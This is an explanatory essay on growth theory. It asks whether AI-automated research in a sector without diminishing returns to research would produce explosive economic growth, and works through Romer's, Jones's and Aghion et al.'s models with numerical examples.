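# Whether a single sector without diminishing returns to research is enough for explosive economic growth

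## The question and the growth theory behind it

In growth economics, explosive growth is growth that speeds up so fast that the equation describing it reaches infinity at a finite date. Rich economies have not grown this way. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of that Nobel laureate's work, puts growth in US income per person at a fairly steady 2 percent a year over about 150 years. The idea that growth could become explosive comes from models in which research produces technology. Better technology makes an economy richer, a richer economy can pay for more research, and more research yields better technology. Two things have kept this loop from making growth explosive. People do the research, and their number does not rise just because technology improves. Most of the evidence also suggests that each advance makes the next one harder.

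The question is whether growth must explode if AI takes over research and there is some field, perhaps software or chip design, where research never gets harder. Such a field grows at a constant percentage rate as long as the effort going into it stays the same, a result that Romer (1990) made famous in *Endogenous Technological Change*. Its growth explodes only if its own progress increases that effort, for example if better software puts more software researchers to work. The outcome also depends on how the field connects to the rest of the economy, since its discoveries may speed up research elsewhere, or its growth may be held back by something that improves slowly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that growth in a network of sectors explodes if the feedback through technology and the feedback through income together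 outweigh diminishing returns. In such a network, a single sector without diminishing returns can be enough.

### Ideas, goods and the inputs an economy can build

The theory starts from a difference between ideas and objects. Only one person at a time can use a given lathe or a given hour of a surgeon's day, but any number of people can use a design, a formula or a program at once without leaving less of it for others. Economists call such ideas nonrival. Jones's example is oral rehydration therapy, the mixture of salts, sugar and water that keeps children with diarrhoea alive. Once somebody had found the recipe, it could save any number of children.

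As a consequence, Romer argued, doubling the factories and workers doubles output, and doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it. His example was an imaginary hard disk maker that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to produce 100,000 drives a year. The firm can double its output by adding a second factory and another 100 workers, using the same design. If it had also spent twice as long on the design and developed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would have produced three times the original storage.

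A simple equation for the yearly output of goods has the same property:

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas. K is capital, such as machines, buildings and chips, and L is human labour. The exponent α measures how strongly output depends on capital, and is about a third in today's economies. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, as in the disk factory, but doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, because the same workers must operate twice as many machines. This is why saving and building alone cannot keep an economy growing.

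*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) distinguishes capital, which accumulates with output, from labour, which does not. A richer economy builds more machines, but being richer does not currently give it more people. Growth economists therefore call capital an accumulable input. Ideas accumulate too, through research instead of saving.

Capital accumulation also amplifies the effect of better technology. A technology that is 1 percent better immediately raises output by 1 percent. Some of the extra output is invested in machines, which raise output further. Once the capital stock has fully adjusted, output is about 1.5 percent higher than it was originally.

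### The ideas production function

Research has a production function of its own, which gives the new technology that a year of work adds:

change in A = constant × R^λ × A^(1−β)

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure the returns to research, traces this law to a 1995 paper by Jones. R is research effort, meaning the number of researchers or of whatever does their work, including computers running AI. The constant converts effort into discoveries. It affects how fast technology grows at the start, but not whether growth then speeds up or slows down.

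The exponent λ, the parallel returns, is the percentage rise in yearly discoveries when research effort at a given time increases by 1 percent. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the discoveries. Economists usually set λ lower to allow for some duplication, such as two laboratories pursuing the same result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, a value from earlier work by Bloom and colleagues, which means that doubling the researchers yields 68 percent more discoveries.

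The degree of diminishing returns, β, describes what happens as technology advances. It is easiest to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of technology (A) halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces. If β is one half, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 29 percent. If β is zero, the growth rate stays the same, and if β is negative, ideas get easier to find and the growth rate rises. When β is one half, a given team makes 41 percent more discoveries a year after each doubling of A, but those discoveries are a smaller percentage of the doubled technology. Diminishing returns in this literature are measured by that percentage, so a field can produce many new results even when its β is well above zero.

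The long-run effect of research effort on technology depends on the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of effort has to equal β times the growth rate of technology. Technology then grows r times as fast as effort, and each doubling of effort produces r doublings of technology in the long run. For the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses its λ of three quarters and a β of 2.4, which makes r about 0.31. Research effort that grows at 4 percent a year then sustains technology growth of 1.25 percent a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the rule is exact only on a balanced growth path, where technology grows at a constant rate. A runaway would end any such path, so the rule would no longer be exact.

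The ratio is also easier to measure than λ or β alone. If research effort grew quickly over a century while technology grew slowly, the data would fit a high λ with a very high β just as well as a low λ with a moderate β. Trammell and Korinek point out that the best-known estimates leave open whether both numbers are large or both are small.

Notation varies between papers, and misreading it can reverse a conclusion. Many economists write the exponent on A as φ, so that φ = 1 − β; Jones has used both forms. In this notation, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives φ + λ > 1 as the condition for a runaway when machines can easily replace researchers. If β is above zero, this is the same condition as r > 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economy under AI automation, uses φ for β itself. Its default values for software are λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32, which make r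 equal to 1.25. Mistaking that φ for the exponent on A would give a β of 0.68 and an r of about 0.59, which is below one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, β is the share of tasks that machines perform. From here on, β always means the degree of diminishing returns, and f is the automated share.

### Four meanings of "no diminishing returns"

Research "without diminishing returns" can mean any of four things, and a field can have one of these properties but lack another.

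The most common meaning is β = 0, which says that past discoveries do not make new ones harder. It does not specify how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Trammell and Korinek describe an extreme version, which some growth theorists favour, where β is zero and λ also falls toward zero as the research force grows, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence. Suppose technology growth can approach 5 percent a year but never exceed it, however many researchers there are. Doubling an already large research force would then add almost nothing to growth, even though discoveries never get harder. Handing the work to an ever larger population of machines would only bring growth closer to 5 percent.

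Others have λ = 1 in mind, which means only that doubling the number of researchers doubles the discoveries made at that moment. Jones reports a whole-economy estimate of about 3 for β, in an equation that sets λ to 1. With these values, r is only a third, and once technology has doubled, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the old rate.

A third usage requires r to be at least one, so that each doubling of research effort eventually produces at least a doubling of technology. Computer chips easily meet this condition, since Jones gives an estimate of about a quarter for their β, which makes r equal to four when λ is one. Ideas about chips still get harder to find, because each doubling of performance cuts the growth rate a given team can achieve by about 16 percent. If the team is human and its size does not change, growth in chip performance fades away, however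 high r is.

The remaining meaning is constant returns to all accumulable inputs together, across the whole economy. If the human population is fixed while the stocks of machines and ideas grow together, the path of growth depends on how much the economy adds to each stock in a year. When these additions rise in the same proportion as the stocks, growth can continue at a constant rate. When they rise by a larger proportion, growth speeds up.

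An economy can meet this condition with an r below one. Suppose machines do all the research while people still help to make the goods, with α at one third, λ at 1 and β at 1.5. Then r is two thirds, and β is well above zero. If technology doubles, output and the number of machines available for research both rise by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, once the capital stock has caught up. Research becomes harder by the same factor, so the extra machines exactly offset the extra difficulty and technology keeps growing at the same rate. This is the borderline case of a condition that Trammell and Korinek set out, building on Aghion and colleagues. When machines do all the research, growth explodes if λ/(1−α) is greater than β. A fixed team of human chip designers does not meet even the borderline, although its r is four.

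That contrast is why the meanings should be kept separate. β, λ and r describe how research responds to effort, but not where the effort comes from.

### How easily one input replaces another

Machines can supply research effort, or any other kind of effort, only to the extent that they can replace people. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, θ. Suppose a pizzeria has two cooks and ovens become almost free. If an oven can do none of a cook's work, the owner soon has as many ovens as the cooks can fill, and another adds nothing. Here θ is near zero. If the new ovens also knead the dough and add the toppings, the owner can expand by buying ovens alone, and θ is above one. When θ is exactly one, the Cobb-Douglas case, each input receives a fixed share of spending regardless of prices, and every extra 1 percent of ovens adds the same small percentage of pizzas. The equation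 for goods given earlier has this form.

The differences are small at first but grow large as ovens are added. In an example where cooks and ovens have equal weight and start at one unit each, the number of ovens rises a thousandfold while the number of cooks stays fixed. If θ is one half, output slightly less than doubles, and no number of ovens can make it double. If θ is one, output rises about 32-fold, and if θ is two, about 266-fold.

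When θ is below one, the scarcer input limits the total, and growth theorists call that input a bottleneck or weak link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the desktop computer as an example. It holds 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

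Whether growth can become explosive depends a good deal on θ. Aghion and colleagues show that at θ = 1, this can happen without full automation. In their example, half the tasks in research and half in goods production are automated, and growth can still be explosive if technology raises output strongly enough. If θ is below one and humans still do a fixed share of the tasks, those tasks limit growth, however small the share.

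### Exponential, accelerating and explosive growth

Growth can accelerate beyond a constant exponential rate in two ways, which Aghion and colleagues call Type I and Type II. In Type I, or accelerating growth, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In Type II, or explosive growth, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Aghion and colleagues interpret Vernor Vinge's technological "singularity" as explosive growth and Ray Kurzweil's as accelerating growth. The table compares both types with ordinary exponential growth, for three technologies that each take ten years to double for the first time.

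| Level of technology (start = 1) | Exponential | Accelerating (Type I) | Explosive (Type II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 10 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 4 | year 20 | year 15 | year 15 |
| 8 | year 30 | year 18.3 | year 17.5 |
| 16 | year 40 | year 20.8 | year 18.8 |
| 32 | year 50 | year 22.8 | year 19.4 |
| 1,024 | year 100 | year 29.3 | year 19.98 |

On the exponential path, every doubling takes ten years. On the accelerating path, the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes ten divided by two, the third takes ten divided by three, and so on. These intervals shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so technology is never infinite. An economy follows roughly this path if machines alone build machines while technology improves at a constant rate. On the explosive path, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the intervals (10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on) never add up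 to more than 20 years. The first two doublings happen on the same dates on both of the faster paths, so it might be hard to tell from early data which of the two an economy was on.

Growth is explosive whenever the growth rate rises in proportion to some positive power p of the level of technology. Technology then becomes infinite after 1/(p × initial growth rate) years. In the table, p is 1 and growth starts at 5 percent a year, so this happens in year 20. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through a software case in which growth accelerates more slowly, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. Research effort rises in proportion to software quality, so p is λ − β, or 0.39. Each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the last, and growth is ten times faster after roughly eight and a half doublings.

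In this model, r determines whether growth explodes, but how abruptly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ and β in the example were both a quarter as large, r would be the same and growth would still explode, but each doubling would take about 93 percent as long as the last.

No economy will reach year 20 on the explosive path. The twelfth doubling would take less than two days, which is too little time to build a factory. Physical limits would also start to constrain growth. Trammell and Korinek, who consider resource limits distant, note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. That leaves ample room at today's growth rates, but an economy whose energy use doubled along with its technology would reach the rate of incoming sunlight in about a dozen doublings. β could also change along the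 way. In the 2019 article, Jones compares research to a diamond mine, where rich veins alternate with poor ones and the diamonds may eventually run out.

The equation must therefore fail at some point before the date at which it reaches infinity. It can still describe the period before it fails, when growth keeps getting faster until something the equation leaves out interferes. Just before year 20, technology is at 128 times its starting level on the explosive path, compared with less than four times on the exponential path. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion in terms of this acceleration, saying that one occurs if AI progress eventually raises the growth rate of technology at a sustained proportional rate.

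Some economists use "explosive" more loosely, to mean growth about ten times faster than today's. An economy that grew at a constant 20 percent a year for decades would be explosive only in this looser sense. An economy that met the mathematical condition could also run into a physical limit long before it grew that fast.

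## One sector with a research workforce set from outside

The simplest test of the inference is an economy with one technology, a β of zero and a fixed number of researchers. People do all the research, so extra machines add nothing to it. Technology then grows at a constant percentage rate, whatever the value of λ.

Romer studied this case in 1990. In his equation, the number of new designs each year equals a constant times the human capital in research times the existing stock of designs. If a team adds 20 designs a year to a stock of 1,000, the stock grows by 2 percent. Once the stock reaches 2,000, the same team adds 40 a year, because it can draw on twice as many solved problems. Romer argues that an engineer working today is more productive than an equally educated one a century ago for the same reason. Technology therefore feeds back strongly into research, but the growth rate stays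 at 2 percent because the stock has doubled too.

Romer also had to show that the engineers would stay in research. In his model, people can work in research or manufacturing, and new designs raise their productivity in both by the same proportion, so neither becomes more attractive relative to the other. If research productivity rose more slowly than the stock of designs, people would move from laboratories to factories and growth would slow further. Romer assumed that research uses no machines. He also held total human capital constant, arguing that each person has limited years to learn and that skills are lost when their owner dies. As a result, the economy's growing wealth doesn't increase its research effort.

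*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes a very different prediction, made by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, that once an ultraintelligent machine existed, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Unlike Romer's engineer, Good's machine is improved by its own research. Each improvement also makes it better at research, so research effort is no longer constant. Even then, "unquestionably" is too strong. If each generation of machines is twice as good as the last but always takes ten years to design, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If the design problems get harder faster than the designers improve, each generation takes longer than the one before.

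### Small departures from β = 0

How much depends on β being exactly zero? With a fixed workforce, a 1 percent rise in technology lowers the growth rate g by β percent. Technology rises by g each year, so the growth rate falls at a proportional rate of β × g:

change in g per year = −β × g²

The solution is easier to see from 1/g, which is 50 years when growth is 2 percent. That is how long technology would take to double if it kept adding the same absolute amount every year. The equation implies that 1/g rises by exactly β each year, so that after t years it has gone from 1/g0 to 1/g0 + βt. Turning this upside down gives the growth rate at time t:

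g(t) = g0 / (1 + β × g0 × t)

The table starts from 2 percent. Its last column uses the whole-economy estimate of about 3 for β.

| Year | β = −0.1 | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 2% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 2% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 3.3% | 2% | 1.4% | 0.15% |
| 400 | 10% | 2% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| 490 | 100% | 2% | 1.0% | 0.07% |

With β at −0.1, 1/g falls from 50 years to zero in 500 years, at which point the growth rate becomes infinite. With β at 0.1, the growth rate halves over the same 500 years. In that case technology still improves without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year.

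In the very long run, then, β = −0.1, β = 0 and β = 0.1 give completely different results. Growth stays steady for ever only if β is exactly zero, which means that the yearly change in A must be exactly proportional to A. Economists call the objection to this requirement the knife-edge objection, or the linearity critique. Robert Solow made the objection in 1994 against earlier models that needed exactly constant returns to capital. He wrote that anyone expecting that kind of luck would "have to believe in the tooth fairy". Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) quote him in *Endogenous Growth* and note that other critics later applied the same argument to models of research.

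The three cases are hard to tell apart over a single century because growth data are too noisy. Technology rises 7.4-fold if β is zero, 6.2-fold if it is 0.1 and 9.3-fold if it is −0.1. In the example, a β of 0.1 lowers growth by about 0.03 percentage points per decade. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) estimated the trend in US growth rates between 1880 and 1987 with a margin of error of about 0.25 percentage points per decade in either direction, which is far too wide to detect a change that small.

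This slowness comes from the low starting growth rate. The time until a singularity (or, for positive β, until the growth rate halves) is 1/g0 divided by the size of β. For a field that starts at 40 percent a year, 1/g0 is only two and a half years, so with a β of −0.1, a fixed team would reach the singularity after 25 years instead of 500.

### A research workforce that grows

Suppose β = 0 and λ = 1 again, but the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year for reasons unrelated to technology. The growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so it also rises by 4 percent a year and doubles about every 17 years. Starting at 2 percent, growth reaches 4 percent after 17 years, 8 percent after 35 and about 100 percent after 98. If λ is three quarters instead, each doubling takes about 23 years.

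Growth accelerates in this case but does not explode. The growth rate doubles every 17 years, so it is finite at any date. It rises at a steady pace because the workforce grows by 4 percent every year, however far technology has advanced. For an explosion, the workforce would have to grow faster as technology improved. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, calls the case of β = 0 with a growing population explosive, but in the terms of Aghion and colleagues it is Type I.

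### Jones's objection

Research workforces have grown a great deal, so the linear model implies that economic growth should have sped up. The link between the size of an economy and its growth rate is called a scale effect. *Product Variety* (2008), a textbook chapter on Romer's model, notes that economists first saw this effect as a strength, since it suggested that larger countries and free-trade areas would grow faster.

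Jones compared the prediction with historical data. The number of scientists and engineers in US research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. With β at zero and λ at 1, five times as many researchers should have raised US growth from 2 percent a year to 10. Instead, income per person grew by 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and by 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987. An economist in 1929 who drew a straight line through the logarithm of past incomes and extended it to 1987 would have overestimated that year's income by only about 5 percent. Jones also found that total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and drifted downward in France and Japan.

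Ideas cross borders, so research effort could be measured across several countries instead of one. The total would still have risen, because effort rose in each country. In *Growth and Ideas* (2004), Jones counts researchers in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States together and finds that their number rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993.

Noise in the growth data makes the evidence against the linear model a little weaker. Jones estimates that average US growth changed by about a tenth of a percentage point between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.69 to +1.88. That range just includes a doubling of growth, but a fivefold rise is far outside it. The evidence against β = 0 is therefore strong if λ is near 1 and weaker if λ is very low.

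### Growth that depends on more researchers

Jones's own solution, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), was to make β positive in Romer's model. Economists call the result semi-endogenous growth. Research still produces the technology, but technology's long-run growth rate is r times that of the research workforce, which is set outside the model. The workforce's fivefold rise between 1950 and 1988 equals growth of about 4.2 percent a year. US income per person grew by 1.91 percent a year over nearly the same period, so r was about 0.45 if the economy was on a steady path.

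The two models predict different effects if a government doubles the share of the workforce in research. With λ at 1, growth doubles permanently if β is zero. If β is 3, growth doubles at first, then falls back to its old rate, and technology ends up 26 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. In the semi-endogenous model, an economy's size therefore still affects the level of technology in the long run, but not its growth rate.

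Some evidence that more people find more ideas comes from prehistory. Jones retells Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that rising seas cut off from one another about 12,000 years ago. When European ships reconnected them around 1500, their ranking by technology matched their original ranking by population. Eurasia and Africa came first, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and tiny Flinders Island, where the people had died out. However, larger regions would have pulled ahead under either model, so the comparison cannot determine the value of β.

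Growth that depends on adding researchers is also limited, because the research share of the workforce cannot exceed 100 percent. At that limit, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of postwar US growth to rising population in the countries that produce ideas. The other 80 percent came, in roughly equal parts, from longer education and a larger share of workers in research, neither of which can keep increasing forever. He concludes that growth could slow substantially at some point. He does not say when, because the research share is still small and countries such as China and India can supply many more researchers.

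### The defence of the linear case

Romer acknowledged how much his result depended on the equation, writing that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result". He gave two reasons for choosing β = 0 apart from convenience. He saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing, and he thought that what happens when technology is vastly more advanced has little bearing on growth today. Jones's data weakened the first reason considerably. The second holds up better, but only for values of β close to zero, where the differences after a century are small.

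Jones grants that the evidence does not necessarily rule out a β of 0.05, which would behave much like zero. But growth held steady at 1.91 percent while the number of researchers rose by 4.2 percent a year, so λ must have been about 0.45 times β. A β of 0.05 is therefore possible only if adding researchers has almost no effect. It would require a λ of about 0.02, so that doubling the number of researchers would raise yearly discoveries by less than 2 percent.

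Defenders of β = 0 can also argue that something else made researchers less productive. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, mentions Patrick Collison's suggestion that red tape and cultural change are to blame, and a model by Dinopoulos and Syropoulos in which rent-seeking grows along with research capacity. The constant in the ideas production function would then have fallen while β stayed at zero. The distinction matters in practice because a country can cut red tape but cannot make undiscovered ideas easier to find. To offset a fivefold rise in researchers at λ = 1, however, the constant would have had to fall by 80 percent, nearly in step with that rise throughout. Jones calls this kind of defense "intellectually unpleasant". Trammell's best guess is that increasing difficulty explains most but not all of the decline in progress per researcher.

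A more popular answer is to assume that β is zero within each product line and that the number of products grows with the population, so that research effort per product does not rise. In *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, Herzer reviews the statistical tests and finds much support for Schumpeterian growth theory, which includes many of these models. He adds that every study he reviewed has limitations, including the use of patent counts to measure knowledge.

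Dalgaard and Kreiner answer the knife-edge objection by showing that growth can continue with a constant population even if β is not zero today, as long as the growth rate that a given workforce achieves settles at some level above zero. Suppose the growth rate is 1 percent plus 1 percent divided by the square root of A, the level of technology, which starts at 1. Growth is 2 percent at first, 1.5 percent when technology has quadrupled and 1.1 percent when it has risen a hundredfold. Research keeps getting harder, but the growth rate never drops below 1 percent, so growth is still exponential in the long run. Dalgaard and Kreiner ask why a new piece of information should become useless for finding further ideas merely because so much other information exists.

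The argument widens the range of equations that give lasting growth, but that growth still depends on a knife-edge condition. In the example, part of the yearly change in A is exactly proportional to A. If that part rose with A^0.9 instead, growth would fade to zero. Another problem with Dalgaard and Kreiner's own example is that it treats knowledge and researchers as good substitutes (an elasticity above one), and the lowest growth rate it allows is the rate at which knowledge would grow with no researchers. They also set explosive growth aside at the outset, so their result cannot show that it is unlikely.

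One can also accept the objection but reply that it applies to every theory of steady growth. Growiec (2010) attributes the knife-edge condition to the assumption of exponential growth itself. Jones notes that Solow's model also needs such a condition, because it assumes that technology grows at a constant percentage rate. He concludes that economists should look for the most believable place to put the exact proportionality, and he finds little reason to put it in research. Physical capital is no better, since its exponent α in the equation for output is only about a third. It is also not obvious that ten hours of study a week add twice as much skill to a person who already has twice as much.

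His preferred candidate is population, since twice as many people with the same habits have twice as many children. Population growth is then proportional to population, but it need not be positive. Dalgaard and Kreiner cite United Nations projections from 1998 in which the G7 countries have about the same population in 2050 as in 1998. If the research workforce also stopped growing and β were 3, growth would follow the last column of the table and drop from 2 percent to half a percent within 50 years.

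## One sector whose progress enlarges its own research effort

A research workforce of people cannot grow much faster than the population for long. A workforce of AI researchers can, because better software lets the same chips do more research. The research group Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest case, in which AI does all the research on AI software and the stock of chips is fixed. A now measures how many hours of human-equivalent research a given amount of computing produces. Research effort R is this efficiency multiplied by the stock of chips, so R rises in proportion to A. The ideas production function becomes:

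growth rate of A = constant × A^λ ÷ A^β = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with technology whenever λ is greater than β, which for a positive β means r > 1. The dividing line is now r = 1 instead of β = 0, as it was for a fixed team of people, so growth can explode even though research keeps getting harder.

With β = 0 and λ = 1, self-improving software that starts at 2 percent growth a year doubles by year 25, when it is growing at 4 percent. Its growth rate reaches 20 percent in year 45 and 100 percent in year 49, and the singularity comes in year 50. Real software improves much faster than 2 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson, who estimate that the computing needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved every year. Starting from that rate, the same equation gives a singularity after about 17 months.

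Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. After a doubling, the AI researchers do twice as much work in a year. If λ is 1 and β is one half (r = 2), the next doubling needs only 41 percent more work than the last, so it takes about 71 percent as long. If β is 2 (r = one half), the next doubling needs four times as much work and takes twice as long. At r = 1, the extra work and the extra productivity cancel out, so every doubling takes the same time and software grows exponentially.

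Better software does not automatically increase research effort. Epoch AI points out that some measures of software progress describe how much computing or data it takes to train a system. A training method that needs less of either does not by itself let the same chips run more AI researchers. Research also needs experiments, which use chips of their own. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes a fixed supply of computing for experiments and assumes an elasticity of substitution θ of one between experiments and thinking. If the two have equal weight, the effective λ is half as large, and the condition for an explosion becomes λ/2 > β. With β = 0 and λ = 1, growth still explodes, but after 100 years instead of 50. A θ below one could prevent the explosion.

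Davidson and Houlden also assume that software has a ceiling, since a given task must require some minimum amount of computing. In their model, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and software can double 30 times, a billionfold improvement, before reaching the ceiling. Then r falls by 0.04 per doubling, so after five doublings it reaches 1 and progress stops accelerating. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling between a millionfold and ten quadrillion times above the software that first automates AI research, a range they describe as partly guesswork. Even a field with no diminishing returns today would face them as it approached such a limit.

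Replacing people with machines might change λ and β as well. Research gets harder for people partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. Aghion and colleagues note that an AI able to absorb far more of existing knowledge might not have this problem. But if research gets harder because the easy discoveries run out, AI would face the same problem. Trammell and Korinek add that λ might be higher for AI, because extra computing can go into larger, closely connected systems, whereas extra people come as separate brains that communicate slowly. The value of r for human researchers may therefore not hold for AI.

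### Machines bought with extra output

Software is a special case because better software lets existing chips do more research immediately. In other sectors, somebody has to build the extra research machines and pay for them out of extra output.

Population growth once drove an older version of this loop. Better farming fed a larger population, which had more ideas about farming. Based on the rough dates in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), world population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, attributes faster-than-exponential growth before 1880 to this feedback and argues that AI systems could restore it by taking the place of the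 extra people. The historical case supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show whether research today responds strongly enough to extra effort for the loop to accelerate again.

Aghion and colleagues study what happens when machines take over only one part of the loop. Suppose first that machines make all the goods, including more machines, while people do the research. Output is then A × K, so doubling the machines doubles output, and

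growth rate of output = growth rate of A + saving rate × A − depreciation rate

Suppose each machine initially produces output worth half its own value each year, the saving rate is 20 percent, 5 percent of machines wear out each year (depreciation), and technology grows at 2 percent a year. Output then grows at 2 + 10 − 5 = 7 percent a year. After 35 years technology has doubled, so each machine produces twice as much and growth is 17 percent. After 70 years it is 37 percent.

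Growth accelerates here but is not explosive, because the growth rate rises only in step with technology, which the human researchers improve at a constant 2 percent a year. Growth accelerates even if research gets much harder. With β = 3, technology would rise by only about 90 percent in a century, but output growth would still rise from 7 percent to about 14 percent.

If machines do all the research while people make all the goods, the result is different. Output is proportional to A, because the number of workers is fixed. With λ = 1 and no depreciation, and leaving out constants, the two growth rates are:

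growth rate of A = K ÷ A^β

growth rate of K = A ÷ K

Multiplying the two growth rates together cancels K and leaves A^(1−β). If β is below one, this product rises without limit as technology advances. Aghion and colleagues show that technology eventually grows faster than the stock of machines, so the square of technology's growth rate exceeds this product. Technology's growth rate therefore rises at least as fast as A^((1−β)/2). Because this exponent is positive, growth is explosive.

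The dividing line is r = 1, as it is for self-improving software, but the feedback is slower because it passes through machines. If β is zero and technology and machines both start out growing at 2 percent a year, the singularity comes after about 79 years instead of 50, because the stock of machines lags further and further behind technology.

Trammell and Korinek find that the whole economy is well short of this line, since the best-known estimate of its r is about one third. At that value, automating research alone would not even sustain exponential growth with a constant population. With a growing population, it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population's growth rate to half of it. It could also provide a large temporary boost. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips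 in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

### Partial automation of both

In the third case from Aghion and colleagues, machines do some of the tasks in research and some in goods production, and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution is one in both. Let f_A be the share of research tasks that machines do, and f_Y the share of people's present tasks in goods production that machines take over. In the equation for output, the exponent on human labour was 1 − α. It now falls to

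u = (1−α) × (1−f_Y)

If labour's exponent is 0.6 today and machines take over half of people's tasks, u is 0.3. With λ = 1 and fixed numbers of workers and researchers, the economy follows two equations:

change in K = constant × A × K^(1−u) − depreciation

change in A = constant × K^(f_A) × A^(1−β)

A 1 percent improvement in technology raises the stock of machines by 1/u percent once investment has caught up. This raises research effort by f_A/u percent, which in the long run supports technology that is f_A/(u × β) percent more advanced. If f_A/(u × β) is greater than one, each round of the loop produces a larger improvement than the one before. In the half-automated economy of Aghion and colleagues, u and f_A are both one half. If β is also one half, 1 percent better technology leads to 2 percent more machines, 1 percent more research effort and finally 2 percent better technology, so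 growth explodes.

The condition was correct, but the proof that Aghion and colleagues published in 2019 contained an error. They tried to extend the argument from fully automated research by multiplying the two growth rates, but the last line, where they combined the exponents, did not follow. Trammell noticed the mistake and supplied a correct proof. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, recounts that he suspected a cleaner proof existed and had long considered the problem an excellent test for AI models. On 13 December 2025 he gave it to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which produced a short proof that Jones wished he had found himself in 2017.

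The proof starts by replacing K and A with two new variables, k = K^u and a = A^β. This removes the diminishing returns of each stock to itself. Leaving out depreciation for the moment, the equations become:

change in k = constant × a^n, where n = 1/β

change in a = constant × k^m, where m = f_A/u

Each variable now depends only on the other. The product m × n equals f_A/(u × β), the same number we got by going around the loop once.

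Next, express k in terms of a. ChatGPT did this by differentiating the equation for a, substituting the equation for k and integrating the result. Dividing one equation by the other is a little quicker, and gives

k^m × dk = constant × a^n × da

Integrating both sides shows that, once the two variables are large, k^(m+1) is roughly proportional to a^(n+1). Putting this back into the equation for a leaves a single variable:

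change in a ≥ constant × a^η, where η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

A variable that follows such an equation reaches infinity in finite time if η is greater than one. That requires m(n+1) > m+1, which simplifies to m × n > 1. In the example with one half everywhere, m is 1, n is 2 and η is 1.5.

The substitution works only if β is positive, since A^0 is always 1. For β = 0, one can use the logarithm of A instead of A^β, and the remaining steps are the same. The growth rate of technology then eventually rises with A^(m/(m+1)). This exponent is positive if machines do any share of research.

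### How much automation explosive growth requires

Rearranging the condition gives the share of research that machines must do:

f_A > β × (1−α) × (1−f_Y)

If λ is not 1, it multiplies f_A on the left. In the table, labour's exponent, 1−α, is 0.6, and β ranges from 0 to 3.1. A β of 0.2 is close to an estimate for computer chips, and 3.1 is close to an estimate for the whole economy.

| β | No new automation of goods (f_Y = 0) | Half of people's goods tasks automated | Equal automation of goods and research |
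|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any positive share | any positive share | any positive share |
| 0.2 | 12% | 6% | 11% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 38% |
| 3.1 | impossible | 93% | 65% |

With β at 3.1 and goods production as it is today, the formula requires automating 186 percent of research, so even full automation of research would not be enough. Automating goods production as well makes it possible to meet the condition, because extra output can then be invested in more machines, which need fewer people to operate them. If automation advances equally in research and goods production, growth becomes explosive once machines do about 65 percent of the tasks in each.

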